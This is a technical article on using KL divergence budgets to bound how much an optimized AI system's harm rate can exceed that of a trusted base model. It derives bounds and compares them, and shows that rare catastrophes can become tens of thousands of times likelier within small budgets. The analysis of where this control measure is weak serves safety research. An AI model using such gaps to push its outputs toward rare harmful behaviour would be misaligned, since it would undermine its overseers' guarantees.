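# Bounding harm with a KL divergence budget: what change-of-measure inequalities guarantee

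## What is a KL budget, and what is it meant to guarantee?

A KL budget is an upper limit on how far an AI system's behaviour may depart from some reference behaviour. The departure is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951. The divergence is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. In the safety setting, one distribution describes what a trusted system would output, and the other describes what a more capable or more heavily optimized system outputs. If the trusted system rarely does harm and the other system stays close to it, then the other system should rarely do harm either, though how rarely depends a good deal on how "close" is defined.

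The idea responds to the fact that any written list of things a system must never do will leave some out. Suppose the system searches for outputs that score well on some measured objective. Jessica Taylor's abstract in *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A rule against insider trading would not prevent the crash, and neither would a hundred other rules unless one of them concerned crashes. Ordinary trading seldom crashes a market, but a strong search for profit might, because search finds options that ordinary behaviour almost never produces.

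Guaranteed safe AI is a family of approaches that try to prove that a system meets a written requirement. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate, ideally a checkable proof, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation also counts as a guarantee, at level 9 on the paper's 0-to-10 scale of verifiers.

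Dalrymple and colleagues' scale for specifications runs from 0 (none at all) to 7 (everything humans might want in every context), and nobody has a level-7 specification. Level 3 means hand-written specifications for limited properties, and even a perfect verifier working from one can prove only those properties. They also warn that measurable stand-ins for harm can track human judgement well in normal conditions but diverge from it once a system optimizes against them.

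The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work along these lines. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) planned a "gatekeeper", an AI that would keep another AI's actions within agreed specifications. A typical specification was an upper bound on the probability that the system harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing. In the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann kept that form of specification but judged international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. Ammann turned the programme towards tools for modelling and verification, with cybersecurity as the first application. Ammann also observes that as proof search scales up, trust comes to depend on the specifications and their surrounding assumptions, so people have to audit those carefully.

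A KL budget is a hedge against harms that the specification misses. It is an addition to the framework's three components. The verifier excludes the harms that the specification names, and the budget is meant to keep the remaining harms nearly as rare as they were under the trusted system. This is attractive because the budget doesn't refer to any particular harm, so any bound that follows from it covers every harmful event that is rare under the trusted system, including events that nobody thought of.

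Working systems already use such budgets. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep the fluency of a capable language model without its verbatim copying of copyrighted books. It uses a "safe" model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, which has had little chance to memorize the books. At each token, the method chooses the next-token distribution closest to the capable model's among those within a set KL divergence of the safe model's. The per-token allowances add up to a limit K for the whole text. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the phrase "KL budget" for a cap on fine-tuning that is meant to leave a model's earlier knowledge intact. Training that subtracts a KL penalty from the reward is closely related, since a penalty of the right size has the same effect as a budget, as *ARES* (2025)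 argues by duality.

### Definitions and a three-output example

Write π0 for the base distribution, the reference distribution over outputs that the designers assume to cause harm rarely. Write π for the selected distribution, the distribution of outputs after training, search or filtering has favoured some of them. An output x is a complete unit, such as a trade, a plan or a whole reply. The density ratio π(x)/π0(x) says how many times likelier x is under π than under π0, and its logarithm is the log-ratio. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio over outputs that come from π:

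KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) ln( π(x) / π0(x) )

Natural logarithms give the KL divergence in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A KL budget of B nats requires KL(π‖π0) to be at most B.

The harm event H is the set of outputs that count as harmful. Its probability under the base is the base harm rate, p = π0(H), and its probability under the selected distribution is q = π(H). Harm severity h(x) is a non-negative measure of how bad an output is, and its mean is the expected harm. If an output's consequences also depend on chance, x can include them. This doesn't change the KL divergence, provided a given output's consequences have the same probabilities whichever system produced it.

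Now take a trading system with only three possible outputs. Optimizing for profit has shifted it from the base probabilities to the selected ones:

| Output | π0 | π | Density ratio | Log-ratio | π × log-ratio | Severity h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious trade | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.2426 | 0 |
| Bold trade | 0.28 | 0.56 | 2 | 0.693 | 0.3882 | 1 |
| Trade that crashes the market | 0.02 | 0.09 | 4.5 | 1.504 | 0.1354 | 100 |

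The sixth column adds up to about 0.281 nats, or 0.405 bits. The cautious trade's term is negative because π makes that trade less likely, but the total can never be negative. The crash has by far the largest density ratio, yet the bold trade contributes almost three times as much to the divergence. That is because the average weights each log-ratio by how often π produces the output, and π still produces the crash only 9% of the time.

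Small departures from the base distribution use little of the KL budget. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* derives the approximation that, near the base, the divergence is half the variance of the log-ratio. Log-ratios with a standard deviation of 0.1 therefore give a divergence of about 0.005 nats, and doubling that standard deviation roughly quadruples the divergence.

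### KL divergence as an amount of selection

The number 0.281 is hard to interpret on its own, but it can be compared with the KL divergence produced by filtering. Suppose we condition the base distribution on an event of probability 1/n, discarding every output outside the event and keeping the relative proportions inside it. Every remaining output becomes n times likelier, so the log-ratio equals ln n wherever the filtered distribution π puts any probability, and the KL divergence is exactly ln n. Keeping one output in ten requires 2.30 nats, one in a thousand requires 6.91, and one in a million requires 13.82. Conversely, a budget of B nats allows keeping only the best (or worst) one in e^B of the base's outputs. The trading system's 0.281 nats would allow discarding about a quarter of the base's outputs, which is mild selection.

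Conditioning also gives the smallest KL divergence from the base of any distribution that stays inside the event, and *ThinkSafe* (2026) contains a short proof. If the base assigns the event probability α, any distribution that stays inside it has a divergence from the base of −ln α plus its divergence from the conditioned base. The second term is zero only for plain conditioning, so any further preference among the permitted outputs increases the divergence.

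Best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the base and keeps the one with the highest reward, has a slightly smaller KL divergence from the base than conditioning on the top 1/n, because the best of n draws sometimes falls outside the top 1/n. The usual formula for its divergence is ln n − (n−1)/n, which gives 5.91 nats for n = 1,000, compared with 6.91 for conditioning. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can be far too high. With two equally likely outputs, the exact divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

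Counting selection in bits predates these methods. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) takes the probability that an outcome at least as good would have occurred without optimization, then computes the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. Achieving the second-best of eight equally likely outcomes scores 2 bits, in an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023). KL divergence ignores how outcomes are ranked and measures only how much selection took place. A system that always picks the second-best of eight equally likely outputs has a divergence of 3 bits, and so does a system that always picks the worst.

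A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* objected that working out the default distribution is basically the entire problem, and asked how anyone knows that a taco is less likely to turn up in the desert than in Berkeley. A KL budget avoids part of this problem when the base is a concrete model that people can sample from, because it is then clear what the base distribution is, even if its safety is less clear.

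Budgets in practice can be large on this scale. He et al. try per-token allowances from 0.1 to 20, with texts of up to 200 tokens. Even the smallest allowance gives a 200-token text a budget of K = 20 nats, enough to condition on an event with a base probability of one in 485 million. A given text may use much less, but a guarantee has to be based on the maximum.

### The change-of-measure identity

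Designers can study the base distribution at leisure. They can draw samples, count the harmful ones and estimate p or the mean of h. What they want is the same information about π, and a line of algebra connects the two. Multiplying and dividing by π0(x) gives

E_π[h] = Σ π(x) h(x) = Σ π0(x) · [π(x)/π0(x)] · h(x) = E_π0[(density ratio) × h]

where E_π and E_π0 are averages under π and π0. Rewriting an average under π in terms of π0 goes by the name of change of measure. For the trading system the right-hand side is 0.70 × 0.5 × 0 + 0.28 × 2 × 1 + 0.02 × 4.5 × 100 = 9.56, against an expected harm of 2.28 under the base. Setting h to 1 on the harm event and 0 elsewhere turns the identity into a statement about probability, and gives q = 0.02 × 4.5 = 0.09.

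So far this is an equality. Anyone who knew h and the density ratio at every output could compute the expected harm exactly and would not need a budget. With a language model, the ratio is easy to compute for a text one already has, but the texts that matter are the harmful ones nobody has found.

A budget provides much less information. The density ratio, L, is never negative, and its average under the base is 1 because π's probabilities sum to 1. Applying the identity to ln L shows that the KL divergence is also an average under the base, E_π0[L ln L]. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses this form in its proofs. A budget alone limits this average to at most B and places no other constraint on L.

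Every bound on harm in the later sections uses partial knowledge of this kind to control the product L × h. This is difficult because L can be large on a small set of outputs while the KL divergence stays within the budget, and h may be large on the same set. The bounds differ in what they assume about h and what further restrictions they place on L.

### Why the direction matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. The asymmetry hardly matters for the trading system, where KL(π0‖π) is 0.261 nats and KL(π‖π0) is 0.281, but it matters a great deal for behaviour that the base never shows. If π0(x) is zero and π(x) is not, the log-ratio at x is infinite, and so is KL(π‖π0), which then exceeds any finite budget. Anything impossible under the base therefore stays impossible under every selected distribution within the budget. This condition is called absolute continuity, and *Generalisation of RLHF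 under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) builds it into the definition of the divergence.

The reverse divergence, KL(π0‖π), averages over the base's outputs, so outputs that the base never produces do not enter the average. Suppose π copies the base 90% of the time and otherwise does something the base never does. Each of the base's outputs is then 0.9 times as likely as before, and KL(π0‖π) is ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105 nats. That is less than half the figure for the trading system, even though 10% of π's outputs are ones the base never produces. A cap on the reverse divergence is therefore unsuitable for preventing new harms, but it does prevent π from dropping anything that the base does, which is useful for preserving abilities.

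Language models rarely get this absolute protection. He et al. assume that their two models give positive probability to the same tokens. This is normally true of models whose last step is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities above zero. A disastrous output then has a tiny but positive probability under the base model. Making that output common adds a finite amount to the KL divergence, equal to a large log-ratio weighted by the output's new probability.

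The two quantities left to bound are q, the probability of the harm event under the selected distribution, and the expected harm E_π[h]. Bounding the expected harm takes more information about the base, because a few very severe outputs can account for most of a mean. In the trading example, the crash accounts for 9 of the 9.56 units. The probability is easier to bound because the largest q that a budget allows depends on the base only through p.

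## How far can a budget raise the probability of a harmful event?

To bound q, the probability of harm under the selected distribution, we only need to know which outputs are harmful. Relabel every output as "harmful" or "not harmful" and compare π with π0 on those two labels alone. "Harmful" has probability p under π0 and q under π, and the divergence between these two yes/no variables is the binary KL:

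kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p))

### Merging outputs cannot increase the divergence

The binary KL is never larger than KL(π‖π0), by the data-processing inequality, which holds for any function of the output. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017) give the intuition in *Fano's inequality for random variables* that transforming the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

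For two labels, the proof needs only the log-sum inequality. Take non-negative numbers a_i that add up to a, and positive numbers b_i that add up to b. Then

Σ a_i ln(a_i/b_i) ≥ a ln(a/b)

The inequality holds because t ln t is convex, so its weighted average over several values of t is at least its value at their weighted average. Here the values are the ratios a_i/b_i, with weights b_i/b. Their weighted average is a/b, and multiplying both sides by b gives the inequality. The two sides are equal when all the ratios are the same.

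Now let a_i and b_i be the probabilities that π and π0 give to each harmful output. They add up to q and p, so the harmful outputs contribute at least q ln(q/p) to the KL divergence. By the same argument the harmless outputs contribute at least (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)). Adding the two gives kl(q‖p) ≤ KL(π‖π0), and a KL budget therefore implies

kl(q‖p) ≤ B

In the trading example, the crash has p = 0.02 and q = 0.09, so kl(q‖p) is 0.068 nats, about a quarter of the full 0.281. The remaining 0.213 nats come from the shift between cautious and bold trades, both of which are harmless by this definition.

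The bound also holds when an output leads to harm only with some probability. Let X(x) be the chance that output x leads to harm. Gerchinovitz and colleagues show that the binary KL between the averages of X under π and π0 is at most KL(π‖π0). They prove this by drawing a uniform random number between 0 and 1 alongside each output and counting the output as harmful when the number is at most X(x). The extra draw has the same distribution under both systems, so it adds nothing to the divergence. The result also covers any severity score between 0 and 1, but severities without an upper limit need the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

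### Solving for the largest q

With p fixed, kl(q‖p) increases steadily from zero at q = p to ln(1/p) at q = 1. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same facts to find the worst-case probability that a system stays in its current state, when the true probability may differ from an estimate by a limited KL divergence. If B is below ln(1/p), exactly one q above p satisfies kl(q‖p) = B, and this is the largest harm probability the budget allows. If B is ln(1/p) or more, the bound is 1. The equation can have another solution below p, which limits how far the probability of harm can fall.

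No elementary formula gives the solution, but bisection finds it quickly:

1. Start with p as the lower end of an interval and 1 as the upper end.
2. Compute kl at the midpoint. If it exceeds B, make the midpoint the new upper end, and otherwise make it the new lower end.
3. Repeat until the interval is short enough, and report the upper end, so that any error is on the safe side.

For p = one in a million and B = 1 nat, bisection finds the largest q whose binary KL is within the budget. The KL is 6.21 at q = 1/2, 2.89 at 1/4, 1.35 at 1/8 and 0.63 at 1/16, so the answer lies between 1/16 and 1/8. At 3/32 the KL is 0.98, just under the budget. Twenty halvings give the answer, 0.0951, to within a millionth. One nat, the divergence that results from keeping the best 37% of the base's outputs, therefore allows a one-in-a-million event to happen almost one time in ten. When the answer is tiny,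 bisecting on ln q is better because it controls the relative error.

### A distribution that reaches the bound

It would be natural to suspect that 9.5% is an artefact of the proof and that a better argument would give something smaller. It isn't. Choose any q between p and 1, multiply the base probability of every harmful output by q/p, and multiply the base probability of everything else by (1−q)/(1−p). The new probabilities add up to 1, and harm has probability q. Every harmful output has log-ratio ln(q/p) and every other output has log-ratio ln((1−q)/(1−p)), so the KL divergence is

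q ln(q/p) + (1−q) ln((1−q)/(1−p)) = kl(q‖p)

The log-sum inequality holds with equality here because the density ratio is constant within the event and constant within its complement. The construction works for every base distribution and every event with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Therefore, no inequality that uses only p and B can give a tighter bound, and any tighter bound requires an extra assumption about π, π0 or the harm.

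For the trading system, the same 0.281 nats could raise the crash probability from 2% to as much as 19.3%, about twice the figure in the example. The distribution that reaches this maximum multiplies the crash probability by 9.7 and the probabilities of the other two trades by 0.82, so the cautious trade falls from 70% to 57.6% and the bold trade from 28% to 23.1%.

In the one-in-a-million case with 1 nat, each harmful output becomes about 95,000 times as likely, and each harmless output becomes 0.905 times as likely. The harmless outputs keep their relative proportions, so someone who saw a thousand harmless outputs from this system could not tell it from the base.

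A budget of B = ln(1/p) is enough to make harm certain. At that budget, the multipliers are 1/p for harmful outcomes and 0 for all others, so the selected distribution is the base distribution conditioned on harm. For a one-in-a-million event, this takes 13.8 nats, less than the 20 nats that a 200-token text gets under He and colleagues' smallest allowance.

Removing harm requires far less divergence. Conditioning the base on the absence of harm produces a divergence of ln(1/(1−p)), which is 0.02 nats for the crash and about a millionth of a nat for a one-in-a-million event. A KL budget therefore barely restricts training that makes a system safer than its base.

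### The same limit applies to useful events

The proof holds for any event, so a budget also limits how much more likely a rare success can become. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) applies the data-processing inequality to such successes in language models that learn mathematical reasoning from their own best attempts. If the original model solves a problem with probability α, any model that solves it with probability at least η > α must have a KL divergence of at least kl(η‖α) from the original.

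Whoever sets the budget faces a trade-off. Raising the success rate on one problem from 1% to 90% requires at least 3.82 nats, and that budget also allows the probability of a one-in-a-million harm to reach 32%. Both changes use the same budget, so they can't both happen in full, but the budget doesn't determine which one happens.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the binary KL to commercial AI systems that give business advice. In Park's model, the vendor's training fixes a budget around the system's usual recommendation, and a customer's prompts can only move the recommendation within that budget. Raising the less favoured option to 50% requires 0.51 nats if its usual probability is 10%, 1.61 nats if it is 1% and 2.76 nats if it is 0.1%. Park also uses the data processing inequality to extend a cap on the model's text to the actions that the text recommends. Park treats these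 thresholds mainly as a drawback, since a customer may have good reasons to want a different recommendation, but notes that the same budget governs both flexibility and safety.

### Simpler bounds that make no use of p

Gerchinovitz and colleagues call the exact bound "unreadable". Bisection computes it for given values of p and B but doesn't show how it depends on them. To get a formula that does, people replace kl(q‖p) with a smaller expression that they can solve for q by hand. Each replacement gives a valid bound, but a higher one than the exact bound.

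Pinsker's inequality comes from the curvature of the binary KL. As a function of q, kl(q‖p) and its slope are both zero at q = p, and its second derivative is 1/(q(1−q)), which is never less than 4. Integrating twice gives kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(q−p)², and so

q ≤ p + √(B/2)

Pinsker's inequality uses a curvature of 4 for every q, but the curvature is 4 only at q = 1/2 and is about a million at q = one in a million. The first small increases in a rare event's probability therefore use much more of the budget than the inequality implies. For p = one in a million and B = 1, Pinsker's bound is 71%, while the exact maximum is 9.5%.

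The inequality has a long history of small improvements. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces it to Pinsker in 1964 and reports that Kullback added a fourth-power term in 1967. With that term, the 71% bound falls to 67%.

Further improvements of this kind are limited. Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *On the Tightness of Pinsker's Bound* (Koolen, 2020) derives the smallest bound on this distance that depends on the KL divergence alone. At 1 nat that bound is 66.4 percentage points, and it is reached by an event whose probability rises from about 26% to about 92%. Any bound that doesn't use p has to cover that event too. The gap between 71% and 9.5% therefore comes almost entirely from leaving out p rather than from looseness in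 Pinsker's argument.

Pinsker's bound also exceeds 1 once B passes 2 nats, whatever p is. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality avoids this. Let

s = √(qp) + √((1−q)(1−p))

This is the average, under the selected distribution's two labels, of the square root of the base probability divided by the selected probability. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so ln s ≥ −kl(q‖p)/2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives s² ≤ 1 − (q−p)². Together these imply that (q−p)² ≤ 1 − e^(−B), or

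q ≤ p + √(1 − e^(−B))

The square root in the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays below 1 for every finite budget. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) recommends this bound as simple, less well known than Pinsker's and arguably more useful, since it is worse only at small divergences, and then by a factor of at most √2. According to *On f-Divergences* (2018), Pinsker's bound is the lower of the two up to 1.594 nats. At that budget, both allow the probability of a harmful event to rise by 89 percentage points, so the Bretagnolle–Huber bound is tighter only at budgets where neither is of much use for limiting harm.

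Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove another version, q ≤ p + 1 − 0.69e^(−B), which is lower for large budgets. At 3 nats it allows a rise of 96.6 percentage points instead of 97.5. In both versions the allowed rise stays below 1, but adding p can push the bound on q above 1.

### Simpler bounds that keep p

The distribution-dependent Pinsker inequality has the same shape as Pinsker's but replaces the constant 2 with the largest factor that works for the given p:

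kl(q‖p) ≥ φ(p)(q−p)², where φ(p) = ln((1−p)/p) / (1−2p)

Solving for q gives

q − p ≤ √( (1−2p)B / ln((1−p)/p) )

At p = 1/2 the factor takes its limiting value of 2, which gives the ordinary Pinsker inequality. The factor grows as p moves away from 1/2, reaching 4.7 at one in a hundred, 6.9 at one in a thousand and 13.8 at one in a million.

Gerchinovitz and colleagues give a short proof. The ratio kl(q‖p)/(q−p)² is half a weighted average of the curvature 1/(t(1−t)) for t between p and q. They use the curvature's convexity and its symmetry about t = 1/2 to show that the ratio is smallest at q = 1−p, where it equals φ(p). Therefore, no larger factor can hold for all q.

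The proof also shows why the refined bound can be loose. It uses the value of the ratio at q = 1−p, which for a rare event means near-certain harm. For a one-in-a-million event and a budget of 1 nat, that value is 13.8, while the ratio at the exact answer, q = 0.095, is about 110. The refined bound therefore gives 27% instead of 9.5%. It is close to the exact bound only when the budget is nearly large enough to make harm certain.

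The factor φ(p) also appears in work on a different problem. Kearns and Saul (1998), in *Large Deviation Methods for Approximate Probabilistic Inference*, wanted to estimate probabilities in large networks of yes/no variables. For a variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, they stated that

ln(1 − p + p·e^t) ≤ tp + t²/(4φ(p)) for every t

Kearns and Saul's inequality implies the refined Pinsker inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ φ(p)(q−p)². For every t, kl(q‖p) is at least tq − ln(1 − p + p·e^t), which by that inequality is at least t(q−p) − t²/(4φ(p)). Choosing t = 2φ(p)(q−p) gives the result.

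Kearns and Saul only sketched a proof of the inequality. In *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012), Berend and Kontorovich report that they could not complete the sketch, so they proved the inequality another way and left the missing step as an open problem. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) credits Schlemm with solving that problem in 2016, and notes that for p below 1/2 the same coefficient already appeared in a bound Hoeffding published in 1963.

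Ordentlich and Weinberger reached the result through information theory. In *A distribution dependent refinement of Pinsker's inequality*, they improve the bound on the distance between two whole distributions by using the best factor for the given base. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)* (2012) notes that the gain is largest when the base is very unbalanced. A language model has so many possible outputs that some event will have a base probability close to 1/2, which brings the factor for total variation distance back to about 2. But the refinement helps here because the harm event is fixed in advance and we know that it is rare.

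The name "refined Pinsker" is ambiguous. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses it for an inequality due to Marton, which helps in estimating a small error rate from a sample.

For rare harms and moderate budgets, a cruder-looking argument does better than either form of Pinsker's inequality. Write the binary KL as

kl(q‖p) = q ln(1/p) + (1−q) ln(1/(1−p)) − h(q), where h(q) = −q ln q − (1−q) ln(1−q)

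The middle term is never negative, and for small p it is tiny, so we can drop it. The function h is the entropy of a yes/no variable, and its maximum is ln 2, at q = 1/2. Hence kl(q‖p) ≥ q ln(1/p) − ln 2, and

q ≤ (B + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

This is the step used to prove Fano's inequality, a standard tool for showing that some statistical problems are hard. Gerchinovitz and colleagues note that ln(2−p) can replace ln 2. The change is negligible for rare events, but at p = 1/2 it brings the bound below 1 for small budgets, whereas the version with ln 2 is never below 1 and so gives no limit.

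The exact bound also has a lower limit. Whenever q is at least p, kl(q‖p) is at most q ln(1/p), so the exact bound is at least B/ln(1/p) unless it has already reached 1. For p equal to one in a million and a budget of 1 nat, the exact bound is between 7.2% and 12.3%. These lower and upper limits differ by ln 2/ln(1/p), which is 5 percentage points at this p for every budget. Both limits depend on p only through its logarithm, which is why the guarantee is weak for rare catastrophes.

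The 5 percentage points become a serious error when the budget is very small. At B = 0.01, the formula gives 5.1%, but the exact bound is 0.16%. As B goes to zero, the exact bound approaches p, while the formula stays at 5.0% because it uses the entropy of a fair coin even when harm is very unlikely.

### The bounds compared

The table lists the exact bound beside the four simpler ones, for budgets below ln(1/p). "Linear" stands for (B + ln 2)/ln(1/p).

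| Base harm rate p | Budget B (nats) | Exact | Linear | Refined Pinsker | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.1 | 25.7% | 34.4% | 29.1% | 32.4% | 40.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 68.9% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 80.7% | 89.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 8.1% | 17.2% | 15.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 35.7% | 36.8% | 47.2% | 71.7% | 80.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 76.8% | 80.2% | 81.0% | over 100% | 98.5% |
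| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 3.7% | 11.5% | 12.1% | 22.5% | 30.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 22.1% | 24.5% | 38.1% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 53.4% | 53.5% | 65.9% | over 100% | 97.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 1.2% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 22.4% | 30.8% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 9.5% | 12.3% | 26.9% | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 | 25.9% | 26.7% | 46.6% | over 100% | 97.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 76.3% | 77.4% | 85.1% | over 100% | 99.998% |

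The linear formula is within about three and a half percentage points of the exact bound in every row with p at or below 1 in 100 and a budget of at least 1 nat. It is almost exact when p is 1 in 1,000 and the budget is 3 nats, because the exact bound there is close to one half, where the entropy is about ln 2. The refined Pinsker bound is the tightest of the simple bounds when harm is common, and also when p is 1 in 100 and the budget is 0.1 nats.

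The Pinsker column hardly changes as the base harm rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, so an engineer who used it would see almost no benefit from making the base system ten thousand times safer. At 1 nat, the exact bound falls from 35.7% to 9.5%, which is a real improvement but a small one for a ten-thousandfold reduction in the base rate.

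## Why does the guarantee say so little about rare catastrophes?

A bound on harm can be too high because its proof doesn't use all the available information. For example, Pinsker's inequality doesn't use p, and the binary KL bound removes this looseness completely by including it. But even a bound equal to the maximum harm over all distributions within the budget can be far above the harm done by the distribution that designers deploy. The trading system's budget of 0.281 nats allowed a crash probability of up to 19.3%, while the distribution in the example crashed the market 9% of the time. A bound that uses only p and B can't close this gap, because that takes information about how π came about.

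Even the exact bound is uncomfortably high for rare catastrophes, because KL divergence can be small even when a rare event becomes many times more likely.

### Rarity counts only through its logarithm

A system might behave like the base except in a fraction q of cases, when it causes a catastrophe that the base causes with a tiny probability p. Catastrophic outputs are then about q/p times as likely as under the base. Their log-ratio, ln(q/p), is weighted by their frequency q, so they add q ln(q/p) to the KL divergence. All other outputs are slightly less likely, which subtracts about q nats when q is small, so the total is a little under q ln(q/p). If the catastrophic outputs keep their base proportions relative to each other, this is the worst-case distribution of the previous section.

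Making the base safer lowers its probability of catastrophe, p, but p appears only inside the logarithm. Causing the catastrophe 1% of the time takes a KL divergence of 0.082 nats if p is one in a million, 0.151 nats if it is one in a billion and 0.220 nats if it is one in a trillion. Each tenfold reduction in p adds only 0.023 nats.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an extreme example from real models. They searched for token sequences that would score highly with a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate a text. Llama 2-chat assigned the best sequence they found a log-probability of about −1,340, or a probability of roughly one in 10^582. A system that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise matched Llama 2-chat would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, slightly less than it takes to make a one-in-a-million event certain.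 Kwa and colleagues' point was that the sequence wasn't worth its divergence, since it would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. The example is discouraging for safety, though, because a budget of 14 nats would allow an output this rare to appear 1% of the time.

The probability of harm scales with the density ratio, because q is p times the ratio, but the divergence averages only the ratio's logarithm. A ratio of 95,000 multiplies the probability of harm by 95,000, while its logarithm is only 11.5. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) makes the same observation about KL penalties in training. The penalty is an average over the trained model's outputs, so it need not grow in proportion to a shift towards rare, extreme outputs.

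The rarer an event is, the larger the factor by which its probability can grow under a fixed budget. With a budget of 1 nat, a one-in-a-thousand event can become 221 times as likely, a one-in-a-million event 95,000 times as likely, and a one-in-a-billion event 59 million times as likely.

### Comparison with a chi-squared cap

Other divergences react to rarity much more strongly. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies training in which a system learns to imitate what it did on its successful attempts. Russo proves that this amounts to seeking improvement under a cap on the chi-squared divergence

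χ²(π‖π0) = Σ (π(x) − π0(x))² / π0(x)

which is the variance of the density ratio under the base. To show how cautious such a cap is, Russo considers one rare action with base probability p and several equally likely common ones, then asks how probable the rare action can become. With a fixed KL budget the answer is of order 1/ln(1/p), and with a fixed chi-squared budget it is of order √p.

In the chi-squared half of the proof, the rare action contributes (q−p)²/p to the sum and no other term is negative, so a budget of ε gives q ≤ p + √(εp). Conversely, Russo raises the rare action's probability to p + c√p and lowers those of all the common actions in proportion. The rare action then contributes c², and the common ones together contribute c²p/(1−p), which vanishes as p shrinks. Any c below √ε therefore fits within the budget once p is small enough.

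For the KL half, merging the common actions into one reduces the question to the binary KL. If q stayed above some fixed level while p went to zero, q ln(q/p) would grow without limit and exceed the budget, so q must go to zero too. Once q is small, q ln(1/p) dominates the other terms, and the largest q the budget allows approaches B/ln(1/p). Conversely, q = c/ln(1/p) fits within the budget for any c below B when p is small enough.

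| Base harm rate p | Largest q with KL at most 1 nat | Largest q with chi-squared at most 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22.1% | 3.3% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.10% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.0032% |
| 1 in a trillion | 4.3% | 0.0001% |

The two caps in the table are not equally strict, since a chi-squared divergence of 1 implies a KL divergence of at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The more useful comparison is how fast each column falls. When the base probability drops a millionfold, from one in a million to one in a trillion, the chi-squared guarantee improves a thousandfold, but the KL guarantee improves by a factor of only about 2.2.

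A formula from insurance mathematics explains both rates. Birghila, Aigner and Engelke (2021), in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence*, wanted the worst-case probability of a very large claim when the fitted model may be wrong. They cover divergences of the form E_π0[f(L)], where L is the density ratio and f is a convex function. For a rare event, nearly all of the worst case's divergence comes from the event itself, where L = q/p, so the largest q roughly solves

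p · f(q/p) = B

For the chi-squared divergence, f grows like L², which gives q ≈ √(Bp). For KL, f is L ln L, and the equation becomes q ln(q/p) = B, which is the approximation from the previous subsection.

If f grows only in proportion to L, the left-hand side is a multiple of q and no longer depends on p, so the worst case doesn't shrink as the event becomes rarer. Birghila and colleagues show this for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. The KL guarantee improves with a safer base only because L ln L grows slightly faster than L.

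### A KL budget controls only the mean of the log-ratio

A more general argument reaches the logarithmic law without looking for the worst case. Choose any threshold t above zero and split the harmful outputs in two. Those with a log-ratio of at most t are at most e^t times as likely as under the base, so their total probability is at most e^t p. The others have a total probability no larger than the chance that π produces any output with a log-ratio above t. Therefore

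q ≤ e^t p + Pr_π(log-ratio > t)

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) uses this step in a proof about differential privacy, a standard for data analysis that limits how much one person's record can change the distribution of published results. Its strictest form caps the log-ratio at every output. Setting t to that cap makes the second term zero, so a bad outcome becomes at most e^t times as likely, however rare it was. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) notes that this cap, unlike weaker conditions, holds "everywhere, not just in expectation".

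A KL budget limits the log-ratio only in expectation, so the second term needs Markov's inequality: a non-negative quantity with mean m exceeds t with probability at most m/t. The log-ratio can be negative, so the inequality applies to its positive part, whose mean is the KL divergence plus the mean size of the negative part. Rewritten as an average under the base, the negative part contributes −L ln L wherever L is below 1. That expression is never more than 1/e, about 0.368, so the positive part has a mean of at most B + 1/e. Hence

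Pr_π(log-ratio > t) ≤ (B + 1/e) / t

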